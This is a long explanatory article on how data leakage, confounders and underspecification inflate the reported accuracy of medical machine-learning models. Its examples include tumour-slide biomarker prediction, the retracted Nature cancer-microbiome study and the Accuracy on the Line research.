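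The test takes little effort, and more researchers could have run it years ago. Niehues and colleagues did run one, using age, sex and tumour location, and acknowledged that for BRAF the model using slides was only slightly better than the one using those three variables.

### What the confusion would do to treatment

Instability and BRAF mutations call for different drugs. Patients whose tumors have instability often respond to immune checkpoint inhibitors, which help the immune system attack the cancer. For the common BRAF mutation V600E, doctors use drugs that block the BRAF protein and related growth signals.

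A hospital that used the instability rule to choose patients for BRAF drugs would select 200 patients, 100 of whom don't have the mutation the drugs target, and miss 40 who have it. Popa and colleagues expect slide models to produce false positives in unstable tumors without the mutation, such as those caused by Lynch syndrome (an inherited disorder of DNA repair), and false negatives in stable tumors with the mutation.

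A wrong prediction could also affect the patient's relatives. BRAF mutations are uncommon in Lynch syndrome, so doctors treat a BRAF mutation in an unstable tumor as a sign that the cancer probably isn't inherited. A model that labeled every unstable tumor as BRAF-mutated would suggest that patients with Lynch syndrome probably don't have it.

Even a model trained to make this distinction can make it poorly. Raju and Bameta trained one to recognize all four combinations of the two biomarkers, and it identified tumours with both at an overall AUROC of 0.91. Of the 413 comparison cases, 375 had neither biomarker, and against those the AUROC was 0.94. Against tumours with instability alone, it was 0.64.

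### Is instability a confounder?

In *Assessing genotype–phenotype correlations in colorectal cancer with deep learning*, Gustav, van Treeck and colleagues (2025) reported the same pattern before the Warwick study appeared. They trained one model to predict many biomarkers at once and tested it on 645 patients from other groups. The biomarkers it predicted best were largely those that accompany instability. Its AUROC for BRAF was 0.78, but among stable tumors its AUROCs for individual mutations were mostly between 0.60 and 0.70. Leaving instability out of the training labels hardly changed the BRAF results, as one would expect if instability is visible in the tissue itself.

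Gustav and colleagues nevertheless describe that appearance as an "integrated phenotype rather than a confounder," which is reasonable given the biology. Popa and colleagues explain that BRAF mutations often lead to a state in which chemical tags switch off many genes. If one of these is the repair gene MLH1, the tumor becomes unstable, which leads to the immune cells and mucus. In such a tumor, the BRAF mutation is one cause of that appearance. Comparing only tumors with the same instability status removes part of the mutation's effect, so a lower score within each group doesn't show that the model learned a false association.

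But the same appearance also has other causes, including Lynch syndrome, and a doctor choosing a BRAF drug needs to know which cause is present. For that decision, the relevant score is the one within each group, whatever researchers call instability.

The slides probably also contain some information about BRAF that the instability rule doesn't use. When Niehues and colleagues trained and tested BRAF models within each group, the AUROC was 0.73 among unstable tumors and 0.66 among stable ones, both above the 0.50 expected by chance. This additional information is much less than 0.82 suggests.

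### The reviewers' objections

In the published peer reviews, one reviewer asked whether the falls occurred only in the models that Dawood and colleagues had chosen, since other groups had reported good results with models that predict several things at once. The researchers added two more models, both built on TITAN, a foundation model trained on 330,000 slides and their pathology reports. One predicted a single biomarker and the other predicted several together.

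| AUROC for TP53, endometrial cancer | TCGA, all | TCGA, high-grade | CPTAC, all | CPTAC, high-grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One biomarker | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Several biomarkers | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.60 |

Both scores fell among high-grade tumors, which answers the objection fairly well. But each model's overall score fell more when moving to the second collection than when restricting the first to high-grade tumors. The collections may differ in many ways besides the link between grade and TP53, so the larger drop is weaker evidence about codependence.

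A second reviewer objected that the study mixed varied populations, and that differences between patients might explain the results better than biology does. The researchers replied that breast cancer patients with and without each biomarker were similar in age and sex, but differed much more in tumour grade. Race differed moderately between patients with and without the estrogen receptor, so they repeated that analysis in 717 White patients, and the score still fell from 0.85 to 0.66. Demographics are therefore an unlikely explanation, but the model may still have relied on traces of the hospital in the images, which Steiner and colleagues say slide models also pick up.

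The same reviewer wanted the researchers to build a better model that accounted for the dependencies. They answered that their aim was evaluation, and that predicting several biomarkers together hadn't solved the problem. They also doubted that larger data sets alone would solve it, because a model would need examples of nearly every combination of mutations.

Two reviewers questioned the models' clinical use. One asked why an oncologist would accept a 90% accurate prediction when a standard laboratory test can measure the estrogen receptor directly. The researchers agreed that current models shouldn't replace such tests. They recommended that developers choose the stratifying factors in advance, report scores for each subgroup and compare every model with a grade-only baseline. The editor accepted the revised paper after hearing back from only one of the three reviewers, who had called the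 first version excellent. The file therefore doesn't show whether the other two found the replies convincing.

### Triage

Dawood and colleagues conclude that slide models may still help hospitals with triage, that is, deciding which tumors to test first or at all, as long as a laboratory test confirms the result. They also see a use for the models in research on old samples with too little tissue left for further tests.

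The case is strongest for instability itself. Popa and colleagues report a trial of one model, Deepath-MSI, on real-world patients. It flagged 94.6% of the unstable tumors and correctly cleared 90.7% of the stable ones, and 34.7% of the tumors it flagged were unstable. These figures imply that about 5% of the tumors had instability. Among 1,000 such patients, the model would flag about 135 for laboratory testing, including 47 of the 50 with instability. The other 865 would not be tested, including the three whose instability the model missed.

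BRAF is harder, because a confirmatory test corrects only the false positives. If a hospital sequenced only the tumors flagged by the invented instability rule, it would test 200, rule out the false positives, and find 100 of the 140 mutations. The other 40 patients with the mutation, all of whom have stable tumors, would never be tested. The overall sensitivity of 71% would not show that the rule finds every mutation in unstable tumors and none in stable ones. A hospital considering such a model therefore needs to know its sensitivity among stable tumors before deciding whom to leave untested.

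## Cancer microbes: a signal created by data processing

The X-rays and tumor slides already contained shortcuts when researchers received them. Researchers can also create a shortcut while preparing data for a model. The best-documented case is in *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach* (Poore, Kopylova and colleagues, *Nature*, 2020).

Some microbes, such as papillomavirus in the cervix and *Helicobacter pylori* in the stomach, cause cancer. Poore and colleagues made the much broader claim that most major cancers have their own mixture of microbes, and that traces of it in the blood could show which cancer a patient has.

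They worked mainly with 18,116 samples of tumors, normal tissue and blood from TCGA, the collection that also supplied many of the tumor slides. A sequencing machine reads the DNA or RNA in a sample as millions of short fragments, called reads, including fragments from any microbes present. They set aside the reads that matched the human genome and compared the rest with a library of nearly 60,000 microbial genomes. They then counted the reads for each genus, a group of related species, and trained models on the counts.

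*Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* (Gihawi, Ge and colleagues, 2023), a reanalysis, reports that most of the original models were between 95% and 100% accurate. They could distinguish 32 of the 33 cancer types from all the others, and 20 types using blood. The strictest version of the original analysis discarded up to 92.3% of the sequence data to guard against contamination. Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article* (2024) counted 610 citations of the retracted paper and described it as key to the founding of a biotech company, Micronoma.

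*Rethinking the tumor microbiome* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) points out that the most important genus for recognizing bladder cancer lives mainly on seaweed, and the most important one for prostate cancer lives in hot vents on the sea floor. Gihawi and colleagues didn't think this oddity alone invalidated the result, but it made them look more closely at the data.

### Human DNA counted as bacteria

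TCGA had compared its reads with an incomplete version of the human genome, so many human reads did not match it and were classified as non-human. Gihawi and colleagues took 1,255 samples from three cancers and compared the reads that had not matched with a newer, complete human genome. On average, between 1.4 and 3.3 million of these reads per sample were human.

The microbial library contained thousands of draft genomes, some of which included pieces of human DNA mislabeled as bacterial. Because the library did not include the human genome, a human read that matched one of these pieces counted as bacterial.

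The original study counted 327,985 reads of *Streptococcus* in one bladder tumor. Gihawi and colleagues found one such read when they used a library of finished bacterial genomes plus the human genome. To trace the other reads, they built a library from all 10,270 *Streptococcus* genomes available in 2016, including drafts. More than 1.4 million pairs of reads from the tumor matched it, and 98.1% of the matching reads were human. When they added the human genome to this library, the count fell to 10,792.

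Errors of this size were typical. *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples* (Ge, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compared its read counts with the original ones for 4,550 of the original samples, excluding any genus in a sample for which both studies had found fewer than ten reads. Half of the original counts in this comparison were at least 56 times too high.

These errors undermine the biological claim, but they don't obviously explain why the models were so accurate, because every sample contains human DNA. *Supervised normalisation can bias microbiome analyses*, a blog post by gtonkinhill (2023), argues that cancer mutations are unlikely to change the false matches enough to tell all the cancer types apart.

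### A shrimp virus in adrenal tumors

Sequencing centers use different equipment and procedures, which leave differences in the data called batch effects. Poore and colleagues adjusted the counts to make samples from different centers comparable, a step called normalization. Their method, Voom-SNM, converts counts to a logarithmic scale and then removes the estimated effects of technical factors such as the center and the hospital.

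*Hepandensovirus*, a shrimp virus, was the most important feature in a model that recognized adrenocortical carcinoma, a cancer of the adrenal gland, in the most strictly decontaminated data.

| *Hepandensovirus* | 79 adrenal tumors | 17,546 other samples |
|---|---|---|
| Reads before normalization | 0 in all 79 | 0 in all but one, which had 2 |
| Value after normalization | 3.078874655 in 71 of them | That value or lower in only 77 |

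Normalization created nearly all the information needed to recognize adrenal cancer from the virus. Before normalization, the virus's AUROC for adrenal tumors was 0.50, no better than chance. Afterwards, a rule that labels every sample with a normalized value at or below 3.078874655 as adrenal cancer finds 90% of the adrenal tumors and mislabels 0.4% of the other samples, for an AUROC of about 0.95.

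The same thing happened when models separated tumors from normal tissue. None of the 906 head and neck samples contained any reads of *Mulikevirus*. After normalization, 38 of the 70 normal samples had the value 3.07584214, and all 70 had lower values than any tumor. The virus became the most important feature in that model too.

Gihawi and colleagues then tested whether such tags were enough to produce accurate models for every cancer. They selected 12,803 tumors and 66 genera for which every original count was zero, so no method could have learned anything from those counts. They replaced the zeros with the corresponding normalized values and trained 32 models with the original study's code. The typical model correctly identified 94% of the tumors of its cancer type and correctly excluded 90% of the others. Fourteen of the 32 models did at least as well as the published ones.

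### How a zero can reveal a hospital

Gihawi and colleagues couldn't say exactly where the normalization had gone wrong. The original researchers had not given it the cancer types, but the sequencing center may have been enough, because it was a strong clue to the cancer type. Zhu and colleagues explain that ten types, including the adrenal cancer, came only from the University of North Carolina's center, while Washington University's center had samples of just four types.

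A simplified version of the adjustment shows how this clue can enter the data. If $x_i$ is the count in sample $i$, $b_i$ is the center that sequenced it, and $\hat a_{b}$ is the estimated effect of center $b$ on that genus, the normalized value is

$$z_i=\log(x_i+1)-\hat a_{b_i}.$$

When the count is zero, the logarithm is also zero, and all that remains is $-\hat a_{b_i}$. Suppose that contaminated reagents give a genus an estimated effect of 2.0 at one center and 0.5 at another. A sample with no reads gets −2.0 at the first and −0.5 at the second. If all the samples of one cancer came from the first center, −2.0 becomes a tag for that cancer. (Voom-SNM is more complicated, and this version doesn't explain the tags on viruses with no reads anywhere.)

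gtonkinhill produced a false signal of this kind with simulated data. The simulation had 200 samples in four batches and two invented diseases with no real difference between them. When the diseases were spread evenly over the batches, SNM added no obvious signal. When each disease was more common in certain batches, the normalized samples clustered by disease. This was a harsher test than the original study, because the simulation told SNM which disease each sample had. Poore and colleagues told it only the type of sample, such as tumor, normal tissue or blood. For the models that separated tumors from normal tissue, however, that was the answer itself.

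### Why the held-out test missed it

The original study normalized the whole collection before splitting it into training and test data, so the test samples had the tags too. A model that had learned the tags from the training data therefore classified the test samples correctly. Cross-validation and a larger test set would have had the same problem, because all the data had been normalized together. A new patient's blood sample would not have a tag for the model to use.

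Splitting the data before normalizing it would have solved only part of the problem. If the researchers had estimated the center effects $\hat a_b$ from the training samples alone, then used them to normalize the test samples, no information would have leaked from the test data into the training data. But a zero would still have been normalized to a different value at each center, and the center would still have been a clue to the cancer because of how TCGA collected its samples. Testing on a center that had supplied no training data could expose this confounder, but not for the ten cancers that came from a single center.

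Shuffling the labels doesn't reveal the tags either. If someone randomly reassigns the cancer types after normalization, accuracy falls to chance whether the model relies on tags or on real microbes. The all-zero data were a better control because everyone knew in advance that they contained no microbes.

### The defense and the retraction

The original team, Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues, replied in February 2024 with *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*. They repeated the analysis within each of seven sequencing centers, where no correction between centers was necessary. Models trained on the raw counts did as well as models trained on the normalized counts and relied on similar genera. The team argued that the models trained on raw counts should have done worse if normalization had created the signal.

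They also searched their library for human DNA and found it in only 583 of 59,963 genomes, about 1%. Removing every affected genus made little difference to the models' scores. This is a fair reply to the claim that human DNA explains the accuracy, but it doesn't show that the counts are correct. Ge and colleagues point out that the human sequences in bacterial genomes often recur many times in human DNA, so a single contaminated genome can produce hundreds of thousands of false matches.

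Sepich-Poore and colleagues applied their critics' counting method to 15,512 samples and kept only microbes associated with humans. Models could still tell 24 cancer types apart, with an average AUROC of about 0.97 for tumors. They acknowledged that the cancers were unevenly distributed across centers and hospitals, and that correcting for these factors could in theory have introduced information about cancer type into the data, but considered the effect minimal in practice.

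*Compositional transformations can reasonably introduce phenotype-associated values into sparse features* (Austin and Korem, 2025) made the narrower argument that a transformation can turn zeros into values associated with a disease without any leakage. It gives the example of dividing each count by the typical count in the same sample. If an analyst first replaces zeros with 0.5, a zero becomes 0.01 in a sample where the typical count is 50, and 0.1 where it is 5. A genus with zero counts in every sample would then separate a cancer with many microbes from one with few, even though each sample was processed separately.

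This is correct as a general warning, but it fits the shrimp virus poorly. Such a calculation would give different values for samples with different contents, whereas 71 adrenal tumors had the same value to nine decimal places. Even where the argument applies, the value for the empty genus only reflects something else about the sample, so it is not evidence that the virus has anything to do with the cancer.

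*Nature* retracted the paper on June 26, 2024. According to the notice, reproduced by Retraction Watch, expert reviewers had examined the criticism and the reply, and some of the conclusions "are no longer supported." All the authors agreed to the retraction. Rob Knight, who led the research, nevertheless maintained that the main conclusions were true, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science*.

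More than a dozen other studies had used the same data. One of them, which predicted patients' survival and response to drugs, has also been retracted. In their *Retraction Note*, Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin write that they could not reproduce their results with an updated method.

### Larger collections and cleaner data

The defenders' best argument was the comparison within each center. Gihawi, Wood and colleagues (2025) weakened it considerably in *The Landscape of Microbial Associations in Human Cancer*. They predicted cancer type from the technical records used in the batch correction, without any microbial data, and had a median AUROC of 0.975. When they divided the data by center, they reached a median of 0.92 using only the hospital or other site that had supplied the tissue. Raw counts from one center could therefore still identify the cancer through contamination from particular hospitals.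 This doesn't prove that the defenders' models worked that way, but equal scores on raw and normalized data can't rule it out.

The team then studied 8,908 patients with 22 types of cancer in a British project, Genomics England, whose samples had much weaker batch effects. The models had a median AUROC of 0.85, but when a typical model identified a tumor as the type it was meant to detect, it was right only 18% of the time. This is because each type makes up a small share of the tumors. The typical model identified 67% of the tumors of its own type and correctly ruled out 85% of the others. If 50 of 1,000 tumors are of that type, such a model flags about 34 of them correctly and 143 others wrongly.

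Only the model for colorectal cancer did significantly better than one that always predicts no. It was right for 95% of the tumors it flagged. The bowel is full of bacteria, so a biologist would expect this result.

In *Biodiversity and biogeography of the multi-kingdom cancer microbiome*, Dohlman, Mjelle and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion from 16,369 tumor genomes. In most cancer types, the microbes left after decontamination were indistinguishable from background, but tumors of the mouth and digestive tract contained real communities of bacteria, fungi and viruses. Colorectal tumors typically had 145 microbial reads per million, compared with 0.7 for glioblastoma, a brain cancer. The samples came from the same British project, so this confirms the earlier finding with a different method but not with new patients.

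The stricter methods still find microbes that cause cancer. Ge and colleagues detected more than 1,000 papillomavirus reads in 50 of 64 cervical tumors. The retracted paper's method, by contrast, did badly even where bacteria are plentiful. *Intratumoral bacteria are immunosuppressive and promote immunotherapy resistance*, a study of head and neck cancer, compared that method's bacterial counts for mouth tumors with counts from a sequencing technique designed for bacteria. The correlation was −0.03, compared with 0.73 for another method of extracting microbes from tumor genomes.

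### Eight kinds of leakage

Normalizing before the split is one of eight kinds of leakage that Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish. They group the eight kinds by whether the researchers failed to separate the training and test data, used information they shouldn't have had, or tested on the wrong cases.

| Group | Kind of leakage | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor separation | No test set | Scoring a model on the patients used to fit it |
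| Poor separation | Preprocessing training and test data together | Normalizing all the tumor samples before the split |
| Poor separation | Selecting features on training and test data together | Choosing the most predictive genes from all patients, then splitting them |
| Poor separation | Duplicates | The same X-ray in both parts |
| Illegitimate information | A feature that gives away the answer | Using blood pressure drugs to predict high blood pressure |
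| Wrong test cases | Training on the future | Fitting a model to data from 2010 and testing its forecasts for 2005 |
| Wrong test cases | Related training and test cases | Different scans of one patient in both parts |
| Wrong test cases | An unrepresentative test set | Testing a diagnostic model only on clear-cut cases |

The antibiotic orders in the sepsis model, which recorded a doctor's suspicion, come close to a feature that gives away the answer.

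Selecting features before splitting the data can greatly inflate test accuracy in biology, where studies often measure thousands of genes in a few dozen patients. Suppose a study has 50 patients and 5,000 yes-or-no genetic markers, each as random as a coin flip. There is about a 90% chance that at least one marker matches the diagnosis in 37 or more patients. If researchers choose that marker using all 50 patients and then split them, it will usually look good in the test data too, because the test patients' data were used to select it.

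The preprint of the survey counts 329 affected papers, somewhat more than the published version. Kapoor and Narayanan compiled this figure from 20 earlier reviews. One review found pitfalls in all 62 of its radiology papers, and others found them in 53 of 100 neuropsychiatry papers and 23 of 41 genomics papers. People tend to review fields where they already suspect trouble, so these shares are weak evidence about science as a whole.

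### Civil war forecasts

Leakage can also determine which model appears better. In the civil war studies, complex models no longer outperformed decades-old logistic regressions once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors.

One error was to fill in missing values using the training and test data together, which can favor a complex model. Suppose that economic growth is missing for most country-years, and a program fills each gap with a typical value for years with the same outcome, 1.2% before a war and 1.5% otherwise. The filled-in values then reveal the outcome, even in the test data.

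The random forest predicts better than the logistic regression because it is better at exploiting the leak. It can learn that growth of exactly 1.2% means war. The logistic regression has to fit a single slope to growth over its whole range, from deep recession to boom, so a difference of 0.3 points barely changes a prediction that also depends on a dozen other variables.

Kapoor and Narayanan note that nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers, and propose a reporting form that would expose them. In the cancer case, outsiders could check the work because the original team had published its raw counts, normalized values and code.

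### How much leakage adds to a score

In *Bias in Machine Learning Associated With Weak Baselines, Data Leakage*, Ellis and Patel measured the effect of leakage on models that predict 607 diseases. The models used blood proteins and demographic data from the UK Biobank, a large collection of British volunteers' health data. Leakage, such as normalizing the data before making the cross-validation splits, raised the average AUROC by 5% to 30%. If those are relative increases, a true AUROC of 0.70 would appear to be between about 0.74 and 0.91.

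The size of the effect must depend on the kind of leak. Subtracting the average of thousands of people from each measurement gives a model almost no information about any one person in the test set, but a step that uses the diagnosis, or something closely tied to it, can reveal nearly everything, as it did with the shrimp virus.

Ellis and Patel also compared the protein models with simple models that used only age, sex and education. For most of the diseases, adding the proteins changed the average AUROC by no more than 10%. A leak can therefore raise a model's score more than all the proteins do.

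## Equal test scores, different behaviour: underspecified medical models

Almost any good learning algorithm would have produced a model that relied on the mark at the first hospital, because doing so gave the best score. In other data sets, a sound rule and a faulty one fit equally well, and which one the model learns depends on chance in training.

A small change to the scanner example produces this situation. Suppose the mark appears on 90% of sick patients' scans and 10% of healthy patients' scans, instead of 95% and 5%. The mark rule is now right for 90% of patients, as is the rule that reads the tissue. If the two rules still make their mistakes independently, each is right half the time when they disagree. Every mixture of the two is therefore also right for 90% of patients, and no other rule based on the mark and the tissue does better. The two rules disagree on 18% of patients at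 the first hospital. At the second, where the mark is unrelated to disease, they disagree on 50%, and only the tissue rule is still right for 90%.

### Many models with nearly the best score

Let $H$ be the set of prediction functions that a training procedure can produce, and $R_P(h)$ the expected loss of $h$ on cases like the training data. For a small tolerance $\varepsilon$, the near-best set is

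$$H_\varepsilon=\{h\in H:\ R_P(h)\le \min_{h'\in H}R_P(h')+\varepsilon\}.$$

The procedure is underspecified for a new distribution $Q$ if this set contains functions $h_1$ and $h_2$ that often disagree there:

$$\Pr_{X\sim Q}\,[\,h_1(X)\neq h_2(X)\,]>\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the most disagreement that the users can accept. On the original distribution, the test scores limit how far two yes-or-no classifiers can differ. At least one of them is wrong wherever they disagree, so their disagreement can't exceed the sum of their error rates, which is 20% in the scanner example. The scores set no such limit on $Q$.

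In 2001, Breiman described sets of near-best models and named the phenomenon the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. A statistician predicting an outcome from five of 30 variables has 142,506 combinations to choose from. Many of them usually fit almost as well as the best one, but each would lead the statistician to a different conclusion about which variables matter. PCS screening also starts from a set of this kind, keeping every model whose error is below a threshold.

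Breiman was worried about interpretation, but D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that the effect also matters to people who only want predictions. They call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many distinct models with equally strong test performance. They distinguish this from a structural mismatch between the training data and the place of use. With the mark on 95% of the sick patients' scans, there is a mismatch, and every well-trained model fails at the second hospital. With the mark on 90%, the procedure is underspecified, and some of the models it returns fail there while others don't. Underspecification is in one way easier to solve, because the developers can switch to a sound model without losing any accuracy at the first hospital. But they need evidence besides the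 test score to find that model.

### The same early epidemic, two forecasts

D'Amour and colleagues introduce the problem with a standard model of epidemics, which divides a population of $N$ people into $S$ who are susceptible, $I$ who are infected and the rest, who have recovered:

$$\frac{dS}{dt}=-\beta\,\frac{SI}{N},\qquad \frac{dI}{dt}=\beta\,\frac{SI}{N}-\frac{I}{D}.$$

Here $\beta$ is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease, and $D$ is the average number of days they stay infectious. At the start almost everyone is susceptible, so $S/N$ is close to 1 and infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta-1/D$. Early case counts therefore determine this difference but not $\beta$ or $D$ separately. When the researchers used different starting values to fit the model to early data, the fits were equally good, but the forecasts diverged.

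Suppose that infections grow by 0.2 per day, which doubles them about every three and a half days. Two of the many pairs of values that fit are these:

| Days infectious, $D$ | Transmission rate, $\beta$ | Early growth rate | Share infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 15% |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 30% |

In a city of a million people, hospitals would have to prepare for about 150,000 more simultaneous infections under the second forecast than under the first. Holding back some of the early days as a test set wouldn't help choose between the two versions, because both predict those days equally well. A doctor's records of how long patients stay infectious could show which version is right.

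### Retinas, skin and kidney records

Training a neural network involves random choices, such as its starting weights and the order of the training cases. A number called the random seed fixes these choices, and developers usually treat it as a technical detail. In the 2020 preprint of their paper, D'Amour and colleagues reported how changing the seed affected several medical models.

In one experiment, researchers trained ten networks to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, from photographs of the eye. The networks differed only in their random seeds. Their AUROCs were nearly the same on ordinary held-out photographs, but varied more on photographs from a type of camera that was not used for the training images.

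Scores vary more on smaller test sets, so the wider spread on the new camera could have been due to sample size alone. The researchers compared the two spreads with a test that accounts for the number of images. The one-sided p-value was 0.007, so chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time. They also plotted the calibration of two of the networks, which was almost identical on the familiar cameras but clearly different on the new one. On the new camera, the same predicted risk therefore corresponded to a different actual risk depending on the seed.

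A second group of ten networks identified skin conditions from photographs. Again, their overall accuracies were similar, but their accuracies varied more (p = 0.03) for patients with skin type IV on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (palest) to VI (darkest). This is weaker evidence than the camera result, because testing several skin types gives several chances to find a p-value that low. The result also shows that underspecification can appear without a new hospital or instrument.

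In the third experiment, the researchers trained 15 networks to predict acute kidney injury from hospital records, varying the random seed and the type of network unit. The networks' area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a model finds more true cases with fewer false alarms, ranged only from 34.59 to 36.61 out of 100. But the records also reflect the staff's routines, such as when they draw blood and which tests they order together. When the researchers altered the recorded times and the selection of laboratory tests, some patients' predictions switched between "at risk" and "not at risk". The patients affected were partly different for two networks that differed only in their seeds.

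Those patients' kidneys were the same, so each switch showed that the prediction depended on hospital routine. However, the alterations were artificial, and a real hospital with different routines might cause more or fewer switches.

Genetic risk scores have the same problem, but its cause is easier to trace. People inherit neighboring DNA variants together, so any of several variants can stand for a whole cluster in a prediction formula. D'Amour and colleagues made many versions of a score for pressure inside the eye by randomly choosing which variant represented each cluster. The choice made little difference to how well the score worked among British participants. The versions' ranking in that group was also a poor guide to their ranking among people of other ancestries (the rank correlation was 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship). The clusters differ between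 populations, so a variant that represents a cluster well in one group may not do so in another.

### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that a model's score in one setting is often an excellent guide to its score in another, which we would not expect if equal test scores routinely concealed such differences. They trained more than 3,000 models, from old methods such as logistic regression to large neural networks, and ran more than 100,000 evaluations. For each task, they plotted every model's accuracy on held-out data from the original source against its accuracy on data from a changed source.

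The points usually fell close to a single line once the researchers rescaled both axes with the probit function $\Phi^{-1}$, which spreads out accuracies near 0% and 100%. The line's $R^2$, the share of variation it explained, was 0.997 for 1,060 models that classified small photographs and were tested on a newly collected set. It was 0.984 for 162 models that classified satellite images, which were tested on images from later years and scored on their worst region. Changing a model's design, settings, training length or amount of training data moved it along the line, not away from it.

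Accuracy can fall in the new setting even when the models lie on the line. Suppose the line has a slope of 1 and an offset of −0.5. A model with 95% accuracy in the original setting then has $\Phi(1.645-0.5)$, or about 87%, in the new one, and a model with 90% has about 78%. The first model is still more accurate, so a buyer who chose it would have chosen correctly. For several pairs of data sets, Miller and colleagues conjecture that accuracy in the original setting determines accuracy in the new one to within one percentage point, for models trained in the usual way on the original data alone.

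*Agreement-on-the-Line* extended the finding to pairs of neural networks. Where accuracy on data from a new source is linearly related to accuracy on the original test data, the share of new cases on which two networks agree is also linearly related to the share of original test cases on which they agree. How often equally accurate networks disagree on the new data is then at least predictable.

Miller and colleagues offer a theory of when to expect a line. In it, each case is a point in $d$ dimensions, and the two classes form round clouds centered at $\mu$ and $-\mu$ with spread $\sigma$. The new setting multiplies the centers by $\alpha$, moves them by a distance $\beta$ in a random direction, and multiplies the spread by $\gamma$. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in the epidemic model.) They prove that any linear classifier trained without knowledge of that direction satisfies, with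 probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{Q})-\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{P})\right|\le\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{d}},$$

where $\delta$ is now the chance that the bound fails. The right-hand side shrinks as $d$ grows, because a random direction in a space of many dimensions is nearly at right angles to whatever direction the classifier uses. The change then affects all classifiers alike.

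A shortcut violates this assumption. When a hospital replaces the scanner that printed the mark, the data change in exactly the direction that the mark rule uses and the tissue rule ignores. Miller and colleagues note that the line can disappear if someone chooses the direction with knowledge of the models. It can also disappear without any malicious choice, if some models rely on a feature that differs between hospitals.

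Their own medical example fits this account. The models had to find breast cancer in small patches of lymph-node tissue, and were tested on patches from a hospital that had supplied no training data. Patches from different hospitals differed largely because of staining and imaging. Among models that were right for 95% of patches from the training hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Averaging each kind of model over ten training runs didn't remove the variation. Training on heavily altered copies of the images reduced it considerably but didn't eliminate it.

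Miller and colleagues say that accuracy in a new setting does not always have a linear relationship with accuracy in the original one. Their work is strong evidence against assuming that every high score is fragile, but a hospital can't assume its own case will resemble the satellite images, where the relationship was strong, rather than the tissue patches, where it was weak.

### Looking inside the average

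Even where the line holds, it describes averages over all the new cases. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a method called OODSelect to look for large groups of new cases in which the order of the models reverses.

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on data from the original source, and measure each one's accuracy on held-out data from that source.
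2. Run every model on all $d$ cases from the new source, and record which cases each model gets right.
3. Choose a group size $S$. Give each new case a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1, then adjust the weights to make the correlation between the models' original accuracies $a$ and their accuracies $a_s$ on the weighted cases as low as possible:

$$\min_{s\in[0,1]^d}\ \operatorname{corr}(a,a_s)+\lambda\Big(S-\sum_j s_j\Big)^2.$$

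The second term keeps the total weight close to $S$.

4. Use 60% of the models to find the group, 20% to tune the search and the last 20% to measure the correlation.
5. Repeat for other sizes, and report the largest group whose correlation is still below −0.3.

The team trained 1,800 models on four public collections of chest X-rays to tell images with any abnormal finding from those with none, then used a fifth collection as the new source. The table gives this result and four others. The last column uses only the models' rank order, so a few unusual models can't dominate it.

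| New cases | Number | Correlation, all cases | Largest reversed group | Correlation in group | Rank correlation in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Tissue patches, one hospital | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Tissue patches, another hospital | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Online comments (toxic or not) | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
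| Wildlife photographs | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 | −0.40 | −0.54 |

Across the collections, the largest group ranged from 6% of the new cases, for a set of sketches, to about 75%, for the chest X-rays. Marzyeh Ghassemi, who led the research at MIT, described the result more strongly to Jarvis (2026) in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, saying that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data".

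The measurements support a weaker claim about the upper end of that range. On those 55,000 X-rays the correlation was −0.46, so the original accuracy explains only about a fifth of the variation between models, and the best model tends to do worse but doesn't necessarily come last. On a smaller group of 30,000 X-rays, 42% of the total, the correlation was −0.99, and the models' order was almost exactly reversed. In the third row of the table the rank correlation is positive, so a few unusual models probably account for the apparent reversal. Salaudeen and colleagues report that using ranks left their conclusions unchanged, which is true of the X-rays but not of that row.

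### What choosing the cases afterwards can show

A search of this kind can make a good model look bad. Suppose model A is right for 900 of 1,000 new patients and model B for 850. Both are right for 820, only A for 80, only B for 30, and neither for 70. If we leave out the 80 patients for whom only A was right, B is right for 850 of the remaining 920 and A for 820, so A is now less accurate than B on a group that includes 92% of the patients. We can find such a group for any two models as long as B is right about someone A gets wrong, and finding it doesn't explain why either model made its errors.

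Salaudeen and colleagues tested this more strictly by measuring the reversal in models that had not been used to choose the cases. Random errors by those models would not have been concentrated in the chosen group. The reversal was weaker but still present when the models used to choose the cases and the models being tested had entirely different designs. The correlation was 0.84 both in random groups of 55,000 X-rays and in the 55,000 that the models most often got wrong, so the method doesn't simply collect difficult images. This is good evidence that more accurate models consistently get certain X-rays wrong that less accurate models get right.

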